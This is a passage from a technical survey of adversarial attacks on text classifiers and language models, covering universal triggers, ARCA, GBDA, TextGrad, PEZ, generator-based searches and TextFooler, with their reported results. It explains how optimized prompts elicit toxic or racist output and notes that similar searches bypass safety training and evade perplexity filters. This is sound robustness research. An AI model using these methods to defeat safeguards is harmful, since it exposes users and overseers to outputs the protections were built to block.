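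Their first target was another classifier of film reviews. They banned words that express sentiment to rule out trivial triggers such as "amazing". The search returned "zoning tapping fiennes", which lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. Another trigger, "comedy comedy blutarsky", lowered accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer triggers worked better. On positive reviews, a one-word trigger lowered accuracy to 46% and a ten-word trigger lowered it to 13%.

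In SNLI, a data set of sentence pairs, the model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second (entailment), contradicts it or does neither. Placing the single word "nobody" before the second sentence lowered one model's accuracy on entailment pairs from 89.49% to 0.03%. The same word lowered the accuracy of another model, which was not used to find the word, from 90.88% to 0.50%.

Part of this drop may be false alarms. If the second sentence is "a man is outdoors", a reader could reasonably read "nobody a man is outdoors" as a contradiction. But "championship" is not a negation, yet it still reduced the first model's accuracy to 0.83%.

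Wallace and colleagues traced the fault to the training data, where some words occur mostly in sentences with one label. "Nobody", for example, has the strongest statistical association with contradiction. The models had learned these associations, and words chosen from the statistics alone worked nearly as well as those chosen with gradients. One such word, "tv", reduced one model's accuracy on entailment pairs to 1.45%. A trigger like this is more informative to a tester than many separate failures because it points to a common cause.

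The team found another shortcut in models that answer questions by selecting a phrase from a paragraph. A trigger containing "donald trump" made the model give that answer to 48.3% of "who" questions. When the researchers shortened each question to "who?", the trigger's success rate rose to 100%, so the model was largely choosing whatever name fit the question word.

Six nonsensical tokens led GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to produce explicitly racist text in 63% of 100 samples. The search for this trigger used thirty hand-written racist statements as target outputs. The same trigger also worked on a version of GPT-2 about three times as large, where the rate was 58%.

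### ARCA

A classifier can fail only by choosing a wrong class from its list, but a language model can write anything, so the tester has to describe what would count as a failure. *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) does this with a score φ(x, o) for a prompt x and an output o. The score can be high, for example, when the prompt is in French and the output is in English. The search looks for a high-scoring pair in which o is what the model writes after x when it always picks the most probable next token.

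That last condition has no useful gradient, because a small change in the probabilities usually leaves the most probable token the same. Jones and colleagues replaced it with a term that rewards probable outputs:

```
maximize  φ(x, o) + λ · log p(o | x)
```

Their algorithm, ARCA, changes one token of the prompt or the output at a time and follows the same loop as above, with two improvements to the score. The gradient at an output token shows how the token affects what comes after it, but not how likely the model is to produce the token itself, so the gradient of log p(o | x) is zero for the last output token. ARCA takes the token's own probability directly from the model's next-token probabilities, which one forward pass gives for the whole vocabulary.

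The other change concerns the Taylor expansion. HotFlip uses the slope at the current token, which may be a poor guide to distant ones. ARCA computes gradients g₁ to g_k with k random tokens in that position and ranks each candidate v by

```
e(v) · (g₁ + … + g_k) / k
```

One experiment by Jones and colleagues isolates the effect of averaging. They fixed the output and searched for prompts that lead to it, so the correction for output tokens made no difference. The targets were toxic comments of one to three tokens from a public data set. For three-token comments on GPT-2, counting only targets that at least one method reached, ARCA succeeded in 58% of runs. AutoPrompt, a HotFlip-style search that uses only the slope at the current token, succeeded in 29%, and GBDA, which works with a continuous stand-in for the text, in 4%.

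The team also searched for prompts that lead to the names of the 100 US senators, with these average success rates:

| Model | Allowed tokens | ARCA | AutoPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (762 million parameters) | any | 72% | 58% |
| GPT-2 | lowercase only | 55% | 30% |
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | any | 58% | 50% |
| GPT-J | lowercase only | 41% | 26% |

GPT-2 continued "Oklahoma Senator" with "John Cornyn", which is a factual error because Cornyn represents Texas. It continued "Russia USPS chairman" with "Ed Markey", but that prompt has no sensible continuation, so it is hard to say what the model should have written. The search also found French-looking prompts with English continuations. For example, GPT-2 continued "faire affluent lieu versdu", which isn't proper French, with "is of the poor".

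When the search was free to choose both the prompt and a toxic output, ARCA reliably found examples and AutoPrompt found none. Jones and colleagues had to measure toxicity word by word for this experiment because, with a neural toxicity classifier in the objective, the search found text that fooled the classifier without being toxic. A strong search can exploit errors in the test oracle as well as errors in the model under test.

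The researchers took 100 three-token prompts that had led GPT-2 to produce toxic comments and gave them to GPT-3, a larger model. GPT-3 produced toxic text for 20 of them.

### How well the score predicts the true change

For a given direction, the score grows in proportion to the distance between the two embeddings, but the Taylor approximation becomes less reliable with distance. The ranking therefore tends to favour the tokens for which the approximation is least reliable. In the invented example, "table", "decent" and "solid" lie 0.92, 0.72 and 0.61 from "good", and their scores follow the same order. *GlitchMiner* (2024) criticizes earlier methods for ignoring this problem.

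*Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning* (2025) describes this problem in a search for token pairs whose internal representations had a chosen similarity. For the model's earlier layers, the tokens with the best gradients did not consistently lower the loss. The researchers suspected that this was like taking too large a step in gradient descent, so they limited the search to tokens with smaller predicted effects and tightened the limit whenever a step failed.

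The gradient accurately predicts the effects of some changes. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) shrank a token's internal representation in one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, and measured the drop in the log-probability of the right answer. For the most influential quarter of cases, the median drop was within about 10% of the gradient's first-order prediction. But shrinking a vector is a much simpler change than swapping a word, and individual cases can have large errors even when the median is accurate.

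In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) tested the estimate on word swaps in prompts for Gemma 2 2B, a model with about two billion parameters. They wanted prompts that strongly activate chosen *features*, which are directions in the model's internal activations that often correspond to a recognizable pattern in the text. They took gradients of a feature's activation rather than of an output loss, but the approximation is the same. For 50 features, they drew replacements at random from the 1,024 with the best scores and recorded which ones raised the activation.

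Within those 1,024 tokens, a better rank hardly made an improvement more likely, but improvements from the top ranks tended to be larger and made up a disproportionate share of the total gain. When tokens were drawn from the whole vocabulary instead, better-ranked ones did produce more improvements. The ranking also misses good candidates. Among tokens to which the model assigned high probability, many improvements came from the very bottom of the ranking, and most of these were punctuation and formatting.

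The score is therefore useful for narrowing down the candidate edits, but poor at picking the best one. *How Perturbations Propagate* supports this with an experiment on GPT-2, in which the program tried to raise the model's loss from its initial 3.92 by replacing up to 30% of a text's tokens.

| Candidates run per position | Loss after the search |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8.91 |
| 50 | 11.03 |
| 100 | 11.65 |

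Random replacements at the positions that the 50-candidate search had changed gave a loss of 8.52, so the gradient's top choice alone seems barely better than chance. This probably understates its value, because the search rejected any replacement that failed to raise the loss and so may have made fewer changes than the random control. With 50 candidates, the search beat random replacement on all six models. On the largest, GPT-2 XL (about 1.5 billion parameters), it reached a loss of 10.34, compared with 8.29 for random replacement. All six models are small by current standards, and the results may not hold for much larger ones.

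### Why the search produces unreadable text

The score does not reward readability. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ strings of five tokens, and hardly any of them are sentences. A search for the most damaging string will therefore nearly always end at nonsense, even if some readable strings do almost as well.

Some objectives directly reward nonsense. In the GPT-2 experiment, the loss was the average negative log-probability of the text's own tokens, which is the logarithm of the text's perplexity. Raising the loss from 3.92 to 11.03 raises the perplexity from about 50 to about 62,000. The vocabulary has only about 50,000 tokens, so the model predicted the altered text worse than it would have by giving every token the same probability.

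To make prompts more fluent, Jones and colleagues added the average log-probability of the prompt's tokens to ARCA's objective, with an adjustable weight. They also made some prompts start with a fixed phrase such as "She said". The resulting prompts were more natural, though many were still odd. Even a mild restriction can greatly reduce the success rate. In the senators experiment, the lowercase rule, which was meant to exclude nonsensical lists of capitalized words, lowered ARCA's success rate by 17 percentage points on both models. AutoPrompt's fell by 28 points on GPT-2, a loss of almost half its successes.

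Cardoso and colleagues tested a fluency penalty in searches for prompts that activate features. Heavier penalties led to lower activations across the whole set of features, though one might hope that a penalty would steer the search away from dead ends. Three raters also scored, from 1 to 5, how clearly the prompts showed the pattern behind each feature. A moderate penalty made no significant difference to their scores, so fluent prompts were not necessarily more informative. Researchers have also used similar searches to find prompts that get around the safety training of language models. In that setting, a fluency penalty helps prompts pass filters that reject text with high perplexity.

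The same conflict arises with universal triggers. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) reports triggers that are effective and look natural to people, but leaves finding the best balance between the two to future work. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) also aims to find sensible triggers, because simple rules can detect strings like "zoning tapping fiennes".

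How natural the prompts are also depends on the model under test. When Jones and colleagues searched, without a fluency term, for prompts that lead to toxic comments, the prompts for GPT-J were more natural than those for GPT-2. The GPT-J prompts' average log-perplexity, measured with GPT-3, was 0.6 to 5 points lower, depending on prompt length.

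## Optimizing over continuous stand-ins for text

HotFlip and its successors keep a real text at every step and use the gradient to rank candidates for the next swap. Another family of methods represents the text as adjustable numbers, follows the gradient for many steps as one would with an image, and then converts the numbers back into words. Replacing a choice among tokens with adjustable numbers is called a *continuous relaxation*.

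### Mixtures of tokens and the rounding gap

The usual relaxation gives every token in the vocabulary a share at each position, with the shares adding up to 1. The model then receives the weighted average of the embeddings:

```
e(π_i) = Σ_v π_i(v) · e(v)
```

Here π_i(v) is the share of token v at position i. A position that is 70% "good" and 30% "decent" has the embedding 0.7·e("good") + 0.3·e("decent"). This mixture isn't readable text, but the model can compute with it, and the model's output changes smoothly as the shares change. If one token has a share of 100%, the mixture is that token's embedding, so every real text can also be represented this way.

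When the search ends, the program has to pick one word per position, and the resulting text can have a higher loss than the mixture it came from. This difference is the *rounding gap*. Suppose a vocabulary has only two words, with the one-dimensional embeddings −1 and +1, and the tester wants to minimize the loss e², where e is the embedding. A mixture with share p of the second word lies at 2p − 1 and has a loss of (2p − 1)². Gradient descent moves p to 1/2, where the loss is 0, but both words have a loss of 1, so the rounding gap is 1. Running the search for longer doesn't close the gap, because the best mixture lies at 0, where there is no word.

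### GBDA

Guo and colleagues proposed GBDA (gradient-based distributional attack), which treats the shares as probabilities from which a program can draw real texts. For a seed of n tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, GBDA keeps an n × V matrix Θ of scores, and a softmax turns each row into probabilities. At the start, the original token in each row has a score of 12 or 15 and all others have 0. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, a score of 12 gives the original token a probability of 84%, and 15 gives it 99%.

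Ideally the program would minimize the average loss over texts drawn from these probabilities. A draw jumps from one token to another, however, so it has no useful gradient. GBDA replaces it with the *Gumbel-softmax*:

```
π̃_i(v) = exp((Θ_iv + g_iv)/T) / Σ_u exp((Θ_iu + g_iu)/T)
```

Each g_iv is a random number, computed as −ln(−ln r) with r drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With this noise, the token with the highest value of Θ_iv + g_iv is an exact sample from the softmax of Θ_i. The formula replaces the choice of the highest value with a smooth approximation, so once the program has drawn the noise, it can differentiate the result with respect to Θ.

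The *temperature* T sets how sharp the choice is. In the table, the second and third columns describe a choice between two tokens whose scores, including noise, are 2 and 1. The last column gives the average loss over many draws for the earlier two-word example with equal scores.

| T | Shares of the two tokens | Rise in first share per unit of score | Average loss, two-word example |
|---|---|---|---|
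| 10 | 0.525 and 0.475 | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.731 and 0.269 | 0.197 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 and 0.00005 | 0.0005 | 0.90 |

A high temperature blurs the mixtures and makes the loss far too optimistic. A low temperature makes the mixtures nearly real words and brings the average loss close to the true value of 1, but most draws then hardly respond to a change in the scores, so the gradient is usually close to zero and occasionally very large. The tester has to compromise on a temperature in between.

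GBDA minimizes a sum of three terms, averaged over draws:

```
L(Θ) = ℓ(π̃, y) + λ_lm · NLL(π̃) + λ_sim · (1 − R(x, π̃))

ℓ = max( φ_y − max_{k≠y} φ_k + κ, 0 )
```

The first term encourages misclassification. Here φ_k is the model's score for class k, and ℓ reaches zero once some wrong class scores at least κ higher than the correct class y. If the correct class scores 4, the best wrong class scores 2 and κ is 3, the loss is 4 − 2 + 3 = 5.

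NLL is the negative log-probability that a language model gives to the text, which equals the number of tokens times the logarithm of the perplexity. For mixtures, GBDA weights each token's log-probability by its share of the mixture. The language model has to use the same vocabulary as the model under test, because both receive the same mixtures. Guo and colleagues had to train a language model with BERT's vocabulary to test BERT.

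R is BERTScore, which measures how similar the altered text is to the seed. A language model computes a vector for each token in both texts, based on the token and the words around it. BERTScore uses these vectors to match each seed token to the most similar token in the altered text, then averages their similarities, giving more weight to rare words.

After 100 steps with ten draws each, GBDA draws up to 100 real texts from the final probabilities and runs the model on each until one fools it. A mixture of tokens therefore doesn't count as a success unless a real text drawn from it also fools the model. Because a user types characters, not tokens, the text must also be tokenized again, which can change the tokens. In one case GBDA chose the tokens "jui" and "cy", and the tokenizer split the resulting word "juicy" into "juic" and "y". Retokenizing changed about 2% of tokens, and Guo and colleagues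 measured all their accuracies after this step.

### What GBDA's similarity score leaves open

GBDA lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy on AG News, a collection of news reports in four topics, from 95.1% to 2.5%. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) had presented a black-box tool that left the accuracy at 10.6%, but without access to the classifier's gradients, which GBDA used. In a fairer comparison, Guo and colleagues optimized the probabilities on GPT-2 and tested the sampled texts on BERT. This lowered the accuracy to 8.8% with an average of 107 queries per text, compared with 213 for BERT-Attack. These 2021 results are for small classifiers.

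The altered texts in the 2.5% experiment had an average cosine similarity of 0.82 to their seeds. Guo and colleagues measured this by turning each text into a single vector with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a separate network, and comparing the vectors' directions. A high value suggests that two texts are about similar things, but it doesn't establish that they make the same claim or have the same correct label, as some of GBDA's own examples show.

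One example comes from MNLI, a data set of sentence pairs with the same task as SNLI. The first sentence says that pesticide concentrations should stay below official values where these exist. The second originally said that there is "no assigned value" for the maximum concentration in water, and the model labeled the pair a contradiction. GBDA changed "no" to "varying", and the model's label changed to entailment. Entailment is a defensible answer for the new pair, so this is probably a false alarm.

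In another example, a report on the European Union's accession talks with Turkey became one about talks with Barcelona, and the classifier moved it from world news to business. The new story is absurd, but a reader would still put it under world news, so it may be a fair test of a topic classifier. The edit damaged the meaning more than changing "no" to "varying" did, at least in the sense that it made the report false. But the correct label stayed the same, and a single similarity score can't separate the two cases.

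The fluency term clearly has an effect. Without it, the same report contained "Thecom Commission" and "accessrage negotiations". But both terms are only penalties added to the loss, so the search can still accept a poor sentence if it fools the classifier by a large enough margin.

The rounding gap is one likely reason GBDA did so much worse than ARCA at finding prompts that make GPT-2 write a given comment. A classifier makes errors on a wide range of inputs, so many draws from a good mixture will cause one. But when a prompt must produce three exact tokens, a draw that differs from the mixture is likely to fail.

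### TextGrad

GBDA's matrix has three million scores for a text of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000, although most successful edits change only a few words. *TEXTGRAD* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) reduced the problem by choosing separately where to edit and which word to put there.

1. A masked language model, which predicts a word from the words on both sides of it, proposes a list of candidates for each position. The program keeps only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and removes antonyms listed in the dictionary WordNet.
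2. Each position i has a number z_i between 0 and 1, the probability of editing it. Each candidate j at that position has a number u_ij, the probability of choosing it. The z_i may add up to at most k, the number of edits allowed, and the u_ij at each position add up to 1.
3. The program draws 20 real edited texts from these probabilities, computes the gradient at each, and averages the gradients.
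4. It moves z and u along the average and then restores the limits. If z has become (0.9, 0.8, 0.1) and k is 1, it subtracts 0.35 from each number and sets negative results to zero, which gives (0.55, 0.45, 0).
5. After 20 such steps, it draws 20 final texts and returns the one with the lowest perplexity among those that fool the classifier. If none does, it starts again from other values, up to ten times.

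In step 3, TextGrad deals with the rounding gap by evaluating the loss only at real texts, even though the probabilities are continuous. In terms of embeddings, the derivative for editing a position is g · (e(new word) − e(old word)). This is HotFlip's score averaged over 20 texts with different combinations of edits, so the estimate partly accounts for how edits work together.

The loss is GBDA's first term with κ = 0, plus a fluency term that measures how much less expected each new word is than the word it replaces. Once the classifier gives a wrong answer, the first term is zero, so the search makes the sentence more fluent instead of making the classifier more confident in its error.

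Hou and colleagues compared TextGrad with seven other methods, allowing edits to at most 25% of the words for all except GBDA, which has no fixed limit. These are the results for a BERT classifier on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews that are either positive or negative:

| Method | Uses gradients | Success | Perplexity | Seconds per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | no | 82.8% | 431 | 1.03 |
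| BERT-Attack | no | 86.4% | 411 | 1.69 |
| BAE-R | no | 86.6% | 287 | 1.15 |
| BBA | no | 86.0% | 421 | 9.41 |
| Greedy search, TextGrad's candidates | no | 87.8% | 428 | not given |
| HotFlip | yes | 56.1% | 278 | not given |
| GBDA | yes | 85.7% | 314 | 11.44 |
| TextGrad | yes | 93.5% | 266 | 3.65 |

TextGrad took about a third of GBDA's time, but two to four times as long as the three fastest black-box tools. The greedy search is the most informative comparison because it chose from the same candidate words, so TextGrad's lead of almost six points over it must come from TextGrad's own search and restarts. TextGrad's perplexity is low partly because it returns the best of up to 20 successful texts, as scored by GPT-2, and Hou and colleagues then graded the texts with a larger model from the same family.

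The advantage did not hold on AG News, where TextGrad succeeded on 74.5% of texts with a perplexity of 303, while BBA succeeded on 74.7% with a perplexity of 147. GBDA succeeded on only 70.3%, although its own paper reports a drop in accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5%, which is a success rate of about 97%. Hou and colleagues had set λ_sim to 200, the top of the range that GBDA's developers used, because lower values gave very poor texts. The two teams also tested different copies of BERT, but a good part of GBDA's reported success probably depended on how far its texts were allowed to stray from the seed.

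In another experiment, Hou and colleagues tested how much sampling real texts helps TextGrad. Removing restarts lowered its success rate on SST-2 from 93.5% to 90.3%. Also removing the sampling from the gradient calculation lowered it to 78.3%, well below that of the greedy search. On AG News, the same two changes lowered it from 74.5% to 68.9% and then to 54.2%. A relaxation that doesn't account for the rounding gap can therefore do worse than a search without gradients.

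The validity of the tests is a bigger problem. Hou and colleagues took 100 SST-2 sentences on which both TextGrad and BAE-R had succeeded and asked four people to label the altered versions. Only 43.5% of TextGrad's texts and 39.75% of BAE-R's kept their original label. Random guessing between the two labels would match the original about half the time, so the edits must often have reversed the sentiment, even though the program had removed listed antonyms. If the same share held for all of TextGrad's successes, its 93.5% success rate would fall to about 41% when counting only valid tests. Hou and colleagues call this evaluation preliminary and did not have people label the unaltered sentences for comparison.

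They also used TextGrad for training. An ordinary BERT classifier had 6.0% accuracy on SST-2 under TextGrad's edits. Four methods that train on perturbed embeddings raised this only to between 6.5% and 10.2%, further evidence that resistance in embedding space carries over poorly to real words. Training on TextGrad's edits raised accuracy under TextGrad to 50.6% and under BERT-Attack from 12.6% to 27.6%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered sentences from 93.1% to 80.4%. Some of that loss may come from the training data, if many of the edited sentences no longer matched their labels.

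GBDA and TextGrad can only replace tokens, so neither can insert or delete a word. *Towards Variable-Length Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2021) describes a white-box method that can do both by using a special blank token. It deletes a word by replacing it with the blank and inserts one by replacing a blank with a word.

### PEZ

Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, developed a simpler method for a different purpose, finding short prompts that make a model do a task well. A *soft prompt* is a sequence of freely adjustable embeddings placed before the input, and a *hard prompt* consists of real tokens. Gradient descent finds good soft prompts easily, but rounding a finished one to the nearest tokens makes it much worse. A tester can reverse the loss and use the same method to find a prompt that makes a model fail.

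Their algorithm, PEZ, keeps two versions of the prompt: a continuous copy P, and the text P′ made of the tokens nearest to it. Each step has three parts:

```
P′ = nearest real tokens to P
g  = gradient of the loss at P′
P  ← P − γ · g
```

Here γ is the step size. At the end, PEZ returns the tokens nearest to P. The gradient is therefore always computed at a real text, while the continuous copy adds up the small steps. In the earlier example, "bad" becomes the nearest token once the embedding has moved 0.4 from "good". A program that takes steps of 0.15 and rounds after each one returns to "good" every time. In PEZ, the copy moves to 0.15, 0.30 and 0.45, and the text changes at the third step. Wen and colleagues took the idea from methods for training networks whose weights can take only a few values, which had already replaced repeated rounding with a continuous copy of the weights.

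PEZ avoids the false success of the two-word example, but it can still fail to settle on a word. If the copy starts at 0.3 with γ = 0.1, the nearest word is +1, where the gradient of e² is 2, so the copy moves to 0.1 and then to −0.1. Now the nearest word is −1, where the gradient is −2, so the copy goes back to 0.1. The text flips between the two words forever and the loss stays at 1, because the gradient at each word pushes the copy toward a point between them. In practice, it helps to keep the best text seen, as *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) does when it runs PEZ for 3,000 steps and returns the highest-scoring prompt.

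Wen and colleagues searched for prompts that help GPT-2 Large classify the sentences in SST-2. A fixed template alone reached 80.8% accuracy. PEZ raised this to 88.1%, and two methods that round after every step reached 87.6% and 88.3%, so the continuous copy brought no clear gain on the model used for the search. It helped more when the researchers used the prompts on other models. On OPT-6.7B, PEZ's prompts reached 72.4%, compared with 65.3% and 61.7% for the other two methods and 58.7% for the template.

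A soft prompt reached 93.4% on GPT-2 Large, about five points higher than a prompt restricted to real tokens. The gap was similar on AG News with four training examples per class, where a soft prompt reached 79.9% and PEZ reached 74.2%. A tester can use these gaps to estimate how much results in embedding space may overstate what real tokens can do.

Prompts made of real tokens can still be unintelligible. Wen and colleagues found many of theirs impossible to interpret, though some contained recognizable clues such as "BBC" for the news task. PEZ has no seed, so only a fluency term pushes its prompts toward readable text. *AdaBoosting Text Prompts for Vision-Language Models* (2026), a study of image classification, reimplements PEZ as the baseline for text prompts optimized with gradients.

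### Searching inside a text generator

The methods so far can move to any string of tokens, so they need an extra term to keep the search near ordinary language. *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds a detector on the finding that adversarial texts tend to lie away from the region that normal texts occupy. One could instead search only inside that region, using a generator that turns any list of numbers into a plausible sentence. The space of these lists, called the generator's *latent space*, is continuous, so the search can again take small steps.

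Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, did this for pictures and text. They trained a generator G, which maps a list z of 100 numbers to a sentence, and an inverter I, which maps a sentence back to a list. For a seed x and a classifier f, they looked for the nearest point whose sentence changes the answer:

```
x* = G(z*),   z* = the z closest to I(x) with f(G(z)) ≠ f(x)
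```

Their search needs no gradients. It draws random points near I(x), turns them into sentences, runs the classifier on each and widens the radius until a prediction changes. A faster version starts with a wide radius and narrows it. With access to the weights, one could instead follow the gradient in latent space, as *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) does for images. That work found no positive association between a classifier's resistance to latent changes and to ordinary pixel changes, so the two kinds of test don't seem interchangeable.

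Zhao and colleagues tested the method on three SNLI classifiers, changing only the second sentence of each pair. In one pair, the first sentence describes a man in jean shorts grilling, and the second, "the man is walking his dog", contradicts it. The search returned "The man is walking by the dog" for the weakest classifier and "A man is winning a race" for the strongest. Both are good English. The sentence about the race still contradicts the one about grilling, by the conventions of this data set, but it is not a version of the sentence it replaced.

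In a small trial, people judged 20 such pairs, with four responses to each question:

| Classifier | Accuracy | Average distance moved in latent space | Judged grammatical | Judged similar to the seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.6% | 0.14 | 86% | 81% |
| TreeLSTM | 89.0% | 0.26 | 78% | 58% |

As with artificial pictures, the search had to go further for the better classifier, and the results resembled the seeds less. Zhao and colleagues used this distance as a label-free measure of robustness. They acknowledge that the method assumes a small move in latent space does not change the class. Training G does not guarantee this, because G learns only to produce likely sentences.

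The drift in meaning matters less if the check applies to the new sentence itself. Zhao and colleagues also tested the version of Google Translate online in October 2017, looking for English sentences with two verbs whose German translation had only one. Starting from "People sitting in a dim restaurant eating", the search found "People sitting in a living room eating", whose German translation left out "eating". The change of room doesn't matter, because the missing verb is an error in the translation of the new sentence.

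In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models*, Ren, Lin and colleagues (2020) used no seed. They trained a generator that takes a random list of numbers and a requested class, such as "negative", and writes a review. Part of its training loss rewards reviews that the classifier under test puts in the wrong class. They used the Gumbel-softmax to pass the gradient of this loss from the classifier back through the chosen words. After training, the generator can write any number of tests without running the classifier again.

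The label now comes from the request, so it is correct only if the generated text belongs to the requested class. Ren and colleagues report that when they trained the generator with only this loss and the usual objective of reproducing real reviews, people usually did not put its text in that class. They therefore added a *discriminator* for each class, a network that learns to tell real reviews of that class from generated ones, and also trained the generator to produce text that the discriminator classifies as real. They report a higher success rate than earlier methods and acceptable quality. But the discriminator is another learned substitute for a human reader, and a generator trained to exploit one network's errors may also exploit the discriminator's.

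### Diffusion models

Newer generators called *diffusion models* allow a more gradual form of the same search. Training adds noise to real examples step by step, and the model learns to reverse each step. To generate something new, the model starts from pure noise and removes it over many steps. A tester can push each intermediate state slightly in the direction that raises the loss of the model under test, and the remaining steps then pull the result back towards normal data.

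Diffusion-based attacks are well developed for images. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, catalogued 18 papers that use diffusion to attack image classifiers and only four that use it against text or language models. They expect several of the image methods to carry over to text, including guidance by a classifier's scores, and note that a diffusion model filling a gap in a text can use the words on both sides. They also report that diffusion-based attacks do not yet match the leading results against top closed models. The results for GBDA, TextGrad and PEZ come from models that are small by current standards.

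Text diffusion meets the same difficulties. Some models add noise to embeddings, which lets the gradient pass through smoothly until the final rounding to words. Others hide tokens and fill them in, so the intermediate states are discrete and the gradient needs a relaxation such as the Gumbel-softmax. In both kinds, the cleaning steps favour likely text, whether or not it keeps the seed's label. *DiffuseDef* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses the cleaning for defence instead. It adds noise to a classifier's internal representation of a text, removes the noise over several steps and averages the results, which made the classifier harder to fool. The method only has to produce a class, so it never needs to convert the cleaned representation back into words.

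## Generating tests without gradients

HotFlip, GBDA and TextGrad need the weights of the model under test. Many testers do without them by first deciding which edits are plausible and then running the model on the edited texts. If each word of a 20-word text has only five acceptable substitutes, there are 100 possible single replacements instead of about a million, and a program can run the model on every one. There are still too many combinations to test, since one or more of the words can be replaced in 6²⁰ − 1, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁵, ways. The program therefore still has to build up its edits step by step, but it can narrow them down without a gradient.

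Alzantot and colleagues avoided gradients because moving every word to a nearby point in embedding space ignores syntax and produces odd sentences. Their method also works on models whose internals are hidden, which they considered a further benefit. This matters more now because companies that sell access to a model usually return only its outputs.

### Four choices in a text search

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, describe a software library that builds every search over text from four parts:

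1. The *transformation* defines the allowed edits, such as replacing a word with a synonym or swapping two letters.
2. The *constraints* reject edited texts that look invalid, for example because a noun has replaced a verb.
3. The *goal function* defines success, such as any wrong class, one particular wrong class or a bad translation.
4. The *search method* decides which edits to try and in what order.

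They sorted 16 published methods this way. HotFlip is the only one of the 16 that uses gradients, and it uses them only to propose edits. These four methods all aim for a wrong class:

| Method | Allowed edits | Main constraints | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip (words) | Replacements with a high gradient score | Similar embedding, same part of speech, at most two edits | Beam search |
| TextFooler | Neighbours in a synonym embedding | Similar embedding, same part of speech, similar sentence | Most important words first |
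| Alzantot and colleagues | Neighbours in a synonym embedding | Similar embedding, likely in context, limited share of words | Genetic search |
| BERT-Attack | Words proposed by a masked language model | Similar sentence, limited share of words | Most important words first |

A search's constraints have to suit its goal. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) discusses a search for English sentences that make a translation model write "22°C" in German. Changing "100°F" to "102°F" in "Save me it's over 100°F" succeeds. A rule against changing the meaning would exclude this edit, although 22°C is the wrong translation for either temperature.

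Rawal and Toneva (2023), in *Perturbed examples reveal invariances shared by language models*, reversed the goal by searching for synonym swaps and typing errors that change one model's output as little as possible. They then checked whether the same changes also had little effect on another model. Because this check needs only the second model's outputs, they could compare OpenAI's commercial InstructGPT models with GPT-2.

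### TextFooler on one sentence

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler. One of the paper's seeds is the film-review sentence "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." The model under test, an LSTM (an older kind of network that reads a text word by word), should classify it as negative. The sentence and its replacements are real, but the probabilities below are invented.

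1. Run the model on the seed, which gives "negative" a probability of 0.90. Then delete each word in turn and run it again. The importance of word w is the drop in the probability of the correct class y:

```
I(w) = F_y(X) − F_y(X without w)
```

Without "contrived", the probability is 0.60, so the word's importance is 0.30. "Situations" scores 0.15 and "totally" scores 0.10. If deleting a word changes the answer, the program also adds the rise in the new answer's probability to that word's score.

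2. Discard very common words such as "the" and "in", and start with the most important word that remains.
3. List up to 50 words whose embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.7 to "contrived". TextFooler uses *counter-fitted* embeddings, which someone has adjusted to pull synonyms together and push apart related words such as "fast" and "slow".
4. Keep only the candidates with the same part of speech.
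5. Put each candidate into the sentence and compare the result with the text before the swap, using the Universal Sentence Encoder. Drop it if the similarity is below a threshold.
6. Run the model on the remaining sentences. If any of them changes the answer, return the one most similar to the seed. Otherwise keep the replacement that lowers the correct probability most and go to the next word.

Here, replacing "contrived" with "engineered" lowers the probability to 0.74. Then replacing "situations" with "circumstances" lowers it to 0.58, and finally replacing "totally" with "fully" lowers it to 0.45, so the model now classifies the sentence as positive. If five candidates per word passed the filters, the search took 1 + 12 + 15 = 28 queries. On the actual data set, where sentences average 20 words, TextFooler made 126 queries per sentence and reduced the LSTM's accuracy from 80.7% to 3.1%.

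The ranking keeps the number of edits low. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words in random positions, a BERT classifier kept 68.3% accuracy on these sentences, but only 11.5% when TextFooler chose the positions. The sentence check makes the search harder. Without it, BERT's accuracy fell to 6.2% and the average number of queries fell from 166 to 131. The check still misses some bad substitutions. TextFooler changed "One man shows the ransom money to the other" to "One man testify the ransom money to the other", because "testify" is a synonym of "show" in another sense.

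### Genetic search and BERT-Attack

TextFooler never changes a word it has already replaced. The genetic search by Alzantot and colleagues instead keeps 60 altered versions of the seed. To alter a version, the program picks a word at random, finds its eight nearest neighbours in a counter-fitted embedding, keeps the four most likely in that context according to a language model, and inserts the one that most raises the probability of the wrong class.

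The program creates each new generation from pairs of parent versions, and it is more likely to choose parents that are closer to fooling the model. The child takes each word from one parent or the other at random, and then the program changes one more word. If one parent has "horrific acting, terrible plot" and the other has "terrible acting, horrific plot", a child may inherit both changes. The search stops after 20 generations.

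In the 2018 experiments, this search fooled an LSTM on 97% of 1,000 IMDB reviews, changing 14.7% of the words on average. Making the same alterations one after another, without a population, succeeded on only 52% of the reviews and changed 19% of the words. The genetic search succeeded on 70% of 500 SNLI pairs and changed 23% of the words in the second sentence. That sentence has only nine words on average, which leaves little room for edits.

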